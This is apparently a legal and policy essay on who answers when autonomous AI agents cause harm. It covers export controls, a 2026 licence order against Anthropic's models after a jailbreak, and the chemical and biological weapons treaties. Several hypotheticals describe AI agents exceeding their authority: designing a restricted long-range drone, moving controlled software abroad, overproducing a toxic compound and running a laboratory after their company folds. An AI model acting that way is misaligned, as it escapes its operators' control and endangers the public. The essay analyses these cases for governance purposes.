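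The usual reply also holds that somebody decided to build the system and somebody decided to deploy it. Even if they couldn't predict its behaviour, they could have known it was unpredictable, and they can answer for choosing to release it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats an AI agent as "a proxy for the intent of its author or designer". *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "deflationists" for people who find the gap unproblematic because they expect existing institutions to cope with any remaining uncertainty, and "fatalists" for people who think nothing can close the gap.

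Recent work answers the reply in two ways. One answer is that the people who made these decisions had too little control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over what an AI agent does autonomously. That is true, but dog owners also lack complete control over their dogs and can still be held responsible for the harm their dogs cause.

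The other answer, which is harder to dismiss, is that too many people made decisions. The developer, the deployer, the user, the output of tools and messages from other AI agents may all shape what an AI agent does. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that people often treat the owner as responsible, but that when AI agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that are hard to work out. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility could become so diffuse that it loses its force. Large organisations have this problem too, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* implies by denying that distributed responsibility is specific to AI. But members of an organisation at least share an employer that can answer for them, whereas the people behind several interacting AI agents may not know of one another.

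Ordinary people still seem to hold the humans responsible. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants held the developer causally responsible even when they saw the AI as playing the leading part. Adding a developer to the story lowered the causal responsibility they assigned to the human user but hardly changed what they assigned to the AI. They rated the developer about the same whether it had ignored its safety evaluations for profit or had never run any. These results describe how people assign responsibility, and people may assign it wrongly.

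The reply from earlier decisions also has a weakness that has little to do with AI, which is that those decisions may not have been bad. A developer may test a model thoroughly, and an operator may deploy it sensibly, with expected benefits well above the expected harms, and the AI agent may still do something terrible. Nobody then deserves blame, just as nobody may deserve it when a well-maintained boiler explodes. Someone can still owe compensation or have a duty to prevent similar harm.

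Several philosophers try to fill the gap with duties of this kind instead of blame. *The Accountability Horizon* lists Goetze, who argues for vicarious responsibility based on people's moral entanglement with their systems, and Tigard, who favours a forward-looking, corrective responsibility. Dual-use controls can take this approach because most of them assign duties before any harm occurs. For example, an export licence requires a named applicant, but the applicant need not have done anything wrong.

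Even a forward-looking duty needs someone to carry it out, and in case 4 there may be no one who can. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical community that comes to trust an AI system to settle its disputes and continues to do so after the system's owner dies. The person who decided to deploy the system can no longer supervise it or switch it off.

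## Knowledge and end use in export control

Export controls start from lists of controlled items. In the United States, an item's classification number and destination country usually determine whether the exporter needs a licence. *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2021) explains that the EU's list combines those of four international groups of supplier states. The exporter's opinion of the customer does not affect a list-based requirement. If a listed laser needs a licence for a particular country, it needs one even when the buyer is a hospital.

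Bromley and Brockmann note that dual-use controls cover many harmless exports, including chemicals for toothpaste and software for self-driving cars. Control lists also miss goods that a weapons programme needs, such as ordinary pumps, valves and computers that no government would list, and a buyer who knows a list's technical limits can order something just below them. In the early 1990s, after learning how many unlisted goods had gone into Iraq's weapons programmes, Western governments adopted catch-all controls, which depend on the end use or end user instead of a list.

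### The American rules

The American catch-all controls are in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. Its officials Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, in *EAR Part 744*, a slide presentation, describe the main end uses that require a licence:

| Section | End use | Where the control applies |
|---|---|---|
| 744.2 | Nuclear explosives, nuclear work without international safeguards, and some sensitive work, such as isotope separation, even with safeguards | Worldwide, except in 22 countries |
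| 744.3 | Systems for delivering weapons of mass destruction | Worldwide, except for French and British nuclear forces |
| 744.3 | Missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 km | 22 countries and territories, including China, Israel and Oman |
| 744.4 | Making, stockpiling or maintaining chemical or biological weapons | Worldwide |
| 744.21 | Military uses | Seven countries, including China and Russia |
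| 744.22 | Military-intelligence uses | Ten countries, including China and Russia |

The nuclear, missile, chemical and biological controls cover every item subject to the regulations, even ordinary ones such as screws. Some of these controls don't depend on a hostile purpose. For example, the 300 km range limit covers a drone for surveying pipelines as well as one for carrying explosives.

An exporter needs a licence under these rules if it has "knowledge" of the end use or end user, or if BIS informs it that one is required. BIS can do this privately, in an "is-informed" letter, or publicly, by adding a company to the Entity List, which names parties that exporters need a licence to supply.

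Under section 772.1 of the regulations, as quoted by the law school blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. The same definition applies to the phrase "reason to know" in the regulations, so that phrase covers less than it seems to.

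In 2004, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing the words "high probability". That standard could have covered exporters who should have known about a forbidden end use but didn't. But the "high probability" wording is still in force, and ordinary carelessness doesn't meet it.

In its 1996 "know your customer" guidance, BIS tells exporters to apply the test by looking for red flags, which are unusual circumstances suggesting an improper end use, end user or destination. If there are none, an exporter can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to check it. If there is a red flag, the exporter must ask questions and then reconsider the sale. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance by applying for a licence, because going ahead could later count as acting with knowledge.

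Firms can't escape this duty by keeping themselves ignorant, which BIS calls self-blinding. A company might, for example, tell its sales staff to stop customers from discussing the end use. BIS warns that such a policy would not protect the company and would usually count against it, and that an employee's knowledge "can be imputed" to the firm. Companies therefore need procedures for getting suspicious facts to senior staff, and BIS may regard not having them as another form of self-blinding.

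The guidance gives 19 examples of red flags. Twelve describe the customer, who may be evasive about the end use, have little business background or offer cash for a very expensive machine. Six describe the order or its delivery, such as an odd shipping route or a freight company named as the final destination. Only the last, which concerns chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, depends largely on engineering. None is about what a product might do on its own after delivery.

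Some red flags would still work if an AI agent placed the order. A small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers is suspicious either way. But BIS also tells exporters to watch for customers who know little about the product, and an AI agent can read the manual in seconds. It can also describe a plausible end use without hesitation, whether or not the description is true. Some flags could produce false alarms, for instance when a customer declines training on a machine that no person will operate.

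### The European rules

European law has a similar structure. Under Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the authorities inform it that the item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that is "aware" of such an intended use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. In the United States, the exporter's knowledge is enough to create the licence requirement. EU governments can also choose to require authorisation when an exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

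Article 5 applies much the same procedure to unlisted surveillance technology that is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. It refers to what the exporter has learned through due diligence, which implies that the exporter has made some enquiries. EUR-Lex summarises this control as covering items "likely to be used" for such purposes, but the article refers to intended use.

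The difference between likely and intended use matters for AI agents because an item's likely use may be one that nobody intends. Suppose a customer buys equipment for lawful work and the customer's AI agent later uses it for something else. Nobody intended that use, so neither article clearly applies. The phrase "may be intended" gives the authorities some flexibility, but it still applies only if someone might intend the use.

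According to EUR-Lex, EU governments can also ban exports of unlisted items, or require authorisation for them, for reasons of public security. This power doesn't depend on anyone's intention, so a government could try to use it for equipment that AI agents tend to misuse. The result could vary by country, since industry associations cited by Bromley and Brockmann already report large differences in how governments apply catch-all controls. Governments also disagreed about when sharing controlled software through the cloud needs a licence, and in 2021 they left the definition of "export" unchanged.

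### Controls on AI chips

In a policy statement, BIS (2025) explained how the catch-all controls apply to chips used to train AI models. It had concluded that access to advanced chips could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An exporter may therefore need a licence to sell chips to a data centre company if it knows that the company will train a model for a customer headquartered in one of those places and that someone will use the model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

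The exporter therefore has to consider both how the chip will be used and what it will be used to produce. The statement also covers chips already abroad, because a change of end use or end user within a country counts as a "transfer" that may need its own licence. BIS added that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rule.

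A Chinese company could still rent American chips in another country's data centre without anyone shipping them to China. BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). To stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way, BIS (2026) issued a new rule, which took effect on 19 November.

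The US Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote access to GPUs adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022.

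Linked data centres count together, so splitting the work among them doesn't avoid the threshold. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already providing that much computing power to such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

Unlike the 2025 statement, the 2026 rule depends on where customers are headquartered and the amount of computing power, regardless of what they do with it. A control can therefore work without proof of a harmful purpose, although exporters must still have knowledge of whom the data centre will serve. But the location of a customer's headquarters is a poor guide to whether its AI agents will cause harm. The rule would not cover an honest French company's AI agent in the same data centre, even if that agent were more likely to cause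 harm than a Chinese customer's. The rule also removed a control on the weights of powerful AI models (the numbers a model learns in training), which BIS had never enforced.

### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against its use in hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn.

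Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes the dispute behind the letter. Someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

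Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

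More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he found that appropriate safeguards against "diversion risks" were in place but reserved the right to change the list at any time.

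On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He based the decision on BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The withdrawal came a week after the lawsuit and removed the order Legion LegalTech was challenging, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful.

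The main legal objection is that using a model remotely may not be an export. Rozenshtein considers what else the government could have been controlling, and the clearest candidate is the weights, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

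The government might instead have treated the model's answers as exports. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use other items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's order covered the models, not particular answers, and that he didn't identify any controlled items the answers would help someone develop.

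That leaves access to the running model. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if there is a "release" of it, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). But Harvard Law Review notes that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

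The House also passed a bill in January 2026 that would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that BIS didn't already have that authority. Rozenshtein is less critical of the government and considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, though he also doubts that remote use counts as an export.

### A dangerous capability treated as a diversion risk

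In practice, the government was concerned about what Fable 5 could do when someone bypassed its safeguards, but Section 744.22 is about who might obtain an item. Lutnick therefore referred to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Harvard Law Review notes that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and that he used a rule about particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

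In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked what facts supported the military-intelligence finding and whether other public models had the same capability. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

The concerns about capability and diversion overlap, because a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes code to exploit them would be useful to foreign intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of a military-intelligence risk had a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Is-informed letters usually concern particular foreign companies suspected of links to weapons work, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export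 Controls Directive"* (2026).

Treating the problem as diversion also determined whom the order covered. If Anthropic had been able to identify its American users, they could have kept using Fable 5 with the same jailbreak. An American company's AI agent could then have broken into another American company's computers to finish a task, without any diversion or foreign user. The emerging-technology power fits that danger somewhat better because it doesn't depend on a suspect end user. But it still covers only exports, so it wouldn't stop the company from using the model in the United States.

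### An honest exporter and an honest customer

In Case 2, a lawful operator's AI agent chooses the harmful means, and there is no foreign spy or dishonest buyer. Suppose an American company sells an unlisted 3D printer to a firm in Oman that inspects oil pipelines. The firm truthfully says it plans to print parts for drones that fly 50 km. A year later, it tells an AI agent to reduce the cost of inspections. The agent calculates that fewer, longer flights would be cheaper, designs a drone with a range of 400 km and starts printing the parts.

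Oman is one of the countries where developing a long-range drone is a restricted end use, even if the drone is meant for inspecting pipelines and nobody wants a weapon. A drone with that range could still carry one.

On these facts, the American exporter complied with the catch-all rules. When it sold the printer, it did not know about a long-range drone and saw no red flags, so it could rely on what the customer said. If it later learns about the drone, it will need a licence to send more parts for that work.

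Laboratory evidence that AI agents often exceed their authority is relevant to whether an exporter could have known that an agent might cause a particular outcome, but it doesn't establish a high probability of that outcome.

An exporter with many customers could be confident that at least one of them would have a problem without knowing which one. Suppose there are 3,000 customers, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance that an AI agent will start a restricted activity. The chance of at least one case is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Knowledge can include awareness of a high probability, but the guidance applies it to a particular transaction, and the probability for each sale is only 0.1%. The exporter would therefore probably not have knowledge, though this is an inference from the rules. The 95% figure could still be a good reason for a different kind of regulation.

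The end user is still the Omani firm. American export law treats end users as persons, and its definition of a person includes companies and governments but doesn't mention AI agents. An end-user check would find the same honest firm before and after the AI agent changed the design. But the end use has changed, and a change of end use within a country counts as a transfer. The firm owns the printer and put the AI agent to work, so BIS would have a good argument that the firm made the transfer, though the rules don't say so directly.

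Whether the firm had knowledge is harder to determine. If a technician saw the design and understood its range, BIS could impute the technician's knowledge to the firm. If the AI agent ran the printer overnight and the only record was in its logs, it is less clear that the firm knew. The law has gaps even for human employees. Discussing a BIS case against Amplifier Research, Export Law Blog notes that neither the definition of knowledge nor the section on violations explains when a company knows something.

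One argument for treating an AI agent's information as the firm's knowledge is that firms could otherwise reduce what they legally know by replacing employees with software. BIS already expects companies to have procedures for passing what employees learn to senior staff. It would make sense to expect the same for what AI agents record.

The definition of knowledge refers to awareness and to facts "known to a person". An AI agent isn't a person under these rules, and companies have always kept records that nobody reads. If every line in a log counted as knowledge, a firm could be liable for something that none of its employees had a realistic chance of noticing.

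The wording best supports a reading between these two. Having an unread log probably doesn't count as knowledge by itself, but refusing to read it could count as wilful avoidance. A firm that turned off logging to avoid bad news would be in a much weaker position than one that checked its logs regularly and missed an entry.

The argument for imputing knowledge is stronger when the information comes from outside the firm. Suppose an exporter uses an AI agent to answer sales enquiries, and a customer writes that the goods are for a missile factory. BIS tells exporters not to cut off information that reaches them in the normal course of business. If the exporter let the agent read the email and complete the sale with no way to alert a person, it would struggle to claim that it didn't know the end use.

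The American developer of the model behind the Omani firm's AI agent might also face questions. Section 744.6 restricts Americans from supporting missile-related activities in Oman, and support can include services. But BIS would again have to show knowledge. A developer that monitors conversations for dangerous requests might learn about the drone before the firm does, so monitoring could increase its legal exposure. A developer that stopped monitoring to avoid that exposure would risk a charge of self-blinding. How these rules apply when a model has done the design work is untested.

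List-based controls handle some versions of case 2 better. An American company might tell an AI agent to cut its hosting costs, and the agent might move an unencrypted copy of listed software to a cheaper server abroad. If the software needs a licence for that country, the company may have made an illegal export, and BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that anyone at the company knew. This avoids the question of what an AI agent knows, but it works only for software and goods that are already listed.

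BIS could also act against the Omani firm without proving knowledge. It could send the printer company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for further sales to the firm. It could put the firm on the Entity List if it had reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe the firm posed a significant risk to US national security or foreign policy interests. Neither step requires BIS to show that the firm meant harm. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process for licences. But BIS would first have to learn about the drone, and the firm can't report it because it hasn't noticed it.

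## Purpose in the biological and chemical weapons treaties

Export law depends on what an exporter knows about a buyer. The biological and chemical weapons treaties bind governments instead. Under their general-purpose criterion, the same flask of toxin can be a medical supply or a weapon, depending on its intended purpose.

The international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov explains in a 2021 introductory note for the UN that Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes, other biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Those purposes include protecting people and preventing disease, for example with vaccines. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such material for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

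Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which OPCW publishes online, covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients for making them. These are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
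- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that don't rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

### Why negotiators chose purpose over a list

In 1925, governments met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade. US Senator Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting poison gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". According to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), the conference's technical committee consulted scientists and learned that peacetime industry used all the materials of chemical warfare every day. One scientist warned that factories could switch to war production almost overnight. An export ban would also have disadvantaged countries without a chemical industry.

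The delegates dropped the trade ban and agreed on the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not their possession. Burton's proposal already referred to purpose, but a customs officer could not have told what a drum of chemicals was for by looking at it. The Trench dates the first complete version of the general-purpose criterion to a draft disarmament treaty of 1932–34.

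The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons broadly, although a list would be easier to apply. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty explains that the definition is meant to cover known, unknown and future chemicals. The Convention's lists, called schedules, identify chemicals for declaration and inspection and do not limit what counts as a weapon. According to the analysis, most governments will probably concentrate on the schedules anyway. A new poison could therefore be illegal as soon as someone makes it but still escape routine inspection.

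### Justification and intention

Writers commonly describe both treaties as depending on intent. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding call the biological treaty's definition "intent-based". *Chemical Warfare Agents*, from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), concludes that governments must determine the intent of a chemical activity or programme. This reading fits the chemical treaty better than the biological one.

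The biological treaty's rule on pathogens and toxins doesn't mention intent. Suppose a vaccine laboratory needs ten vials of a virus a year and has 10,000. The other 9,990 have no peaceful justification, whether the director is planning an attack, ordered too many by mistake or didn't know about them. An inspector could establish this from the stock and the laboratory's work without knowing the director's intent.

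The biological weapons treaty uses what Tuzmukhamedov calls a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. Its negotiators could instead have written a definition based on intent. A 1970 report for the World Health Organization described biological weapons as including biological agents that "are intended for use in war", and Tuzmukhamedov presumes that the negotiators took it into account.

Purpose still matters under this criterion, since a quantity that suits a vaccine factory may be far too much for a university. The holder's own account may also be the best evidence of what a stock is for. Bijl and colleagues note that governments have often resisted inspections by arguing that weapons development can look like peaceful research or biodefence. The separate ban on delivery equipment covers only equipment designed for hostile use. But a government can show that a stock of virus has no peaceful justification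 without showing that anyone wanted a weapon.

The chemical treaty does refer to intention, and uses types and quantities to check it. In a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996), the law professor Abram Chayes, the biologist Matthew Meselson and the lawyer Justin Smith gave the example of a country with a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with a riot-control chemical. A few shells might be useful for training soldiers to protect themselves, but a stockpile would not be, and police have no legitimate use for howitzer shells. The stockpile is therefore a chemical weapon even if the government insists that it is for riot control.

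The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't require proof of a hostile intention. As the U.S. government reads Article II, all toxic chemicals are weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. On this reading, a toxic chemical made by an AI agent could be a weapon even if no human had any plans for it.

### Pathogens and chemicals designed by AI

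In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model to propose toxic molecules. The model generated tens of thousands that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of scientific advisers. In 2025, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, aiming to treat bacterial infections. Some of the designs worked in the laboratory.

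The treaties still apply when AI designs the agent. The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar phrase. Bijl and colleagues conclude that AI-designed pathogens are biological weapons if someone uses them with hostile intent, because the classification depends on purpose rather than technology. The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention supports this conclusion and goes further, since it bans a pathogen with no peaceful justification even before anyone uses it or shows hostility.

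Some critics see gaps in the treaties. Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) warn of an "accountability vacuum" in *Redefining Biological Weapons*. They describe a hacker who alters an order at a DNA synthesis company so that its machine prints the DNA for a toxin instead of a harmless protein. They want to add "digital systems, computer code" to the definition of a biological weapon.

But they accept that the end product in such cases is already a biological weapon. Their new wording would also apply only to code designed "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It could cover the hacker's program, but not an ordinary AI agent that ordered the same DNA while trying to finish a lawful task.

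It is harder to say how the treaties apply to a design that exists only as a file. Keeping the file is not stockpiling a weapon, because a file is neither a chemical nor a microbe. But both treaties ban developing weapons as well as making them, and design is normally part of development. A government that commissioned designs for a new nerve gas for its army would arguably be in breach before its chemists had made anything.

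Sending a design to someone else could also be a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans helping "anyone" to acquire a chemical weapon. The equivalent ban in the Biological Weapons Convention names only States, groups of States and international organisations, although Resolution 1540 now requires governments to deny support to non-State actors.

These arguments depend on what the people involved plan to do with the design. Urbina and colleagues had a research purpose, which the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. The OPCW's advisers recommend that it explore using AI to map the chemicals around known weapons and find new ways of making them, to prepare for future threats. It would be odd if following that advice counted as developing chemical weapons.

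If an AI agent designs a harmful substance unprompted, there may be no human plan from which to judge the design's purpose. Quantity isn't useful evidence either, because one copy of the design file could be enough to make any amount of the substance. The treaties are therefore weakest before anyone makes the substance, and governments have to rely more on other checks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

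### When an AI agent starts the work

The OPCW's advisers describe AI systems that can pursue a broad objective for long periods, try several strategies at once, and coordinate design and testing with little human guidance. Connected to a remotely operated laboratory, such a system could in principle make a complex molecule without its user handling any ingredients.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't specify whose intention counts. This may not matter in case 2, where a lawful operator's AI agent chooses a harmful means. Suppose a pesticide company tells an AI agent to find a cheaper way to kill beetles. The agent chooses a compound that is as deadly to people as to beetles, and has an automated laboratory make 20 kg of it for field trials that need 200 g.

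The company intended the compound for farming and the AI agent also aimed to kill beetles, so the purpose is permitted whichever of them we consider. But the laboratory has made 100 times as much as the trials need, and that quantity isn't consistent with the purpose. Read literally, Article II makes at least the extra 19.8 kg a chemical weapon, even though the company only wanted to sell pesticide.

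A court might avoid that result. Chayes, Meselson and Smith rely on the rule that lawyers should interpret a treaty in light of its object and purpose, and a beetle trial that went wrong is very different from chemical warfare. The company's position would be even stronger if the AI agent had made the right amount, since many lawful pesticides are poisonous to people. Good faith is therefore a strong argument for the company, but the treaty's wording doesn't make it a complete defence.

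The purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention is simpler. Suppose a vaccine company's AI agent grows a more contagious strain of a poultry virus to test a vaccine. The strain is lawful under Article I if vaccine work justifies that type of virus in that quantity. If it doesn't, the ban covers the strain, whether a scientist, a thief or an AI agent decided to grow it.

In case 4, nobody directs the AI agent. Suppose the pesticide company goes bankrupt, but the agent still has access to a prepaid laboratory and keeps making the compound. No human intends the new batches for farming or any other purpose. On a literal reading, the exception for permitted purposes doesn't apply, so the batches are chemical weapons by default.

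That reading probably proves too much, because it would also turn toxic waste and accidental by-products into weapons. Elsewhere in Article II, negotiators dealt with unwanted production by setting a numerical limit. A plant that makes a Schedule 1 chemical, the category that includes traditional chemical weapons, isn't a weapons production facility if all of these are true:

1. The chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work.
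2. It makes up no more than 3% of the total product.
3. The plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

A plant with an output of 500 tonnes could therefore produce up to 15 tonnes of such a by-product.

The definition of a production facility depends very little on intent, apart from its exceptions. It covers equipment designed, built or merely used to make a Schedule 1 chemical, unless the plant's capacity is below one tonne or it is the one small facility that a country may keep for permitted work. If an AI agent used a large plant to make such a chemical as its main product, the plant could meet the definition even though no human had planned the production. The government would then have to declare the plant and either destroy it or get special permission to convert it.

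Case 4 could also be decided by treating the AI agent's goal as the relevant intention. The bankrupt company's agent is still trying to kill beetles, so a stock of poison that no human wanted would have a permitted purpose. Looking only at human intentions has the opposite problem, because it could classify every unplanned toxic by-product as a weapon.

The biological treaty again avoids this difficulty. If the vaccine company closed and its AI agent kept growing the poultry virus, the end of the vaccine work would leave the virus without a justification unless someone else had a peaceful use for it.

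### The duty to prevent the work

Even if the pesticide or the virus meets the definition of a weapon, the company hasn't broken the treaty, because only States are parties to it. The government may not have developed or acquired anything itself, and its responsibility comes mainly from its duties to control what happens on its territory.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must destroy chemical weapons located anywhere under their jurisdiction or control. According to the U.S. government, this duty applies regardless of who owns or possesses the weapons. If a bankrupt company's poison counts as a chemical weapon, the government must destroy it even if there is nobody to prosecute.

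The two treaties use different verbs for the duty to stop such work beforehand, which matters for AI agents. According to OPCW's summary, Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to pass laws that prohibit individuals and companies from doing what the treaty forbids. An AI agent is neither. A country might make it a crime to knowingly produce a chemical weapon, which would cover the malicious operator in case 1 but could miss everyone in cases 2 and 4.

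Article VI requires governments to adopt measures to ensure that people develop, produce and use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes, according to VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from a non-profit that helps countries apply such treaties. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention similarly requires any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" banned activities. Punishing culprits afterwards might satisfy "prohibit", but preventing the work in cases 2 and 4 would require further measures, such as licences for automated laboratories or human approval for unusual batches.

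These duties are the best basis in the treaties for controlling AI agents that have no malicious operator. However, they don't specify what a government must do about automated laboratories, and a government that had never heard of such an incident could reasonably claim that special measures weren't yet necessary.

Location may also complicate matters. Suppose the company is in Brazil, the AI agent runs on servers in Ireland and the laboratory is in Canada. Canada clearly has jurisdiction over the laboratory, but it is less clear what Ireland would have to do about instructions passing through a server. According to the U.S. government, negotiators in the chemical weapons talks couldn't agree whether a State "controls" a chemical that a company it partly owns develops abroad, so they tied jurisdiction and control to places. That approach works less well for an AI agent, which can move to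 another server, than for physical items such as drums and freezers.

### Verification and the talks in Geneva

The two treaties differ greatly in how far compliance can be checked. The OPCW has inspectors, but its advisers warn that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give only a partial picture once people can order experiments remotely. They recommend a list of warning signs for governments that includes making toxic chemicals without a legitimate context, unusual queries to chemical design tools and rapid work on new precursors.

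These signs could reveal an AI agent as well as a terrorist, because no one needs to know the motive to spot them. They could also cause many false alarms, since drug companies buy AI agents to do rapid work on new compounds. The advisers include unintentional acts in "misuse", but the causes they list, such as lack of awareness and relying too much on automated outputs, are all human failings. None of their 16 recommendations would change the definition of a chemical weapon.

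The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Bijl and colleagues propose a way to assess laboratories that doesn't require direct proof of hostile intent. They would grade each laboratory from 1 (good) to 4 (worst) on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, then average the grades. An overall grade of 4 could lead to an investigation.

An abandoned laboratory would probably get bad grades on all four criteria, which is the right result for case 4. Case 2 could go unnoticed, however. If an AI agent did very dangerous work in an otherwise well-run and open laboratory, the grades might be 4, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 1.75, which suggests minor shortcomings in peaceful research. Requiring a closer look whenever technical risk is graded 4 would fix this.

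Governments are a long way from agreeing on any such system. Talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, and in 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to try again to strengthen the treaty. The group's draft report would create one mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They were still settling what future discussions of verification should cover.

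The figure makes the talks look closer to success than they are. The group works by consensus, and a government's agreement to one paragraph does not bind it if the whole report fails. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, while the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the verification text.

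The scientific advice mechanism is the part most relevant to AI. At the August session, the group's chair cited recent reports of AI-designed viruses unlike any in nature and warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and govern them. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, had reported on a trial run of an advisory body, in which participants discussed AI but didn't try to make recommendations. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, held further discussions alongside the August session on the design of a lasting body.

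Delegates still disagree about how often the advisers should report. Some want annual reports to member States, while others want States to consider the reports only at the review conferences held every five years. On the slower schedule, governments could be discussing AI models that developers had replaced years earlier.

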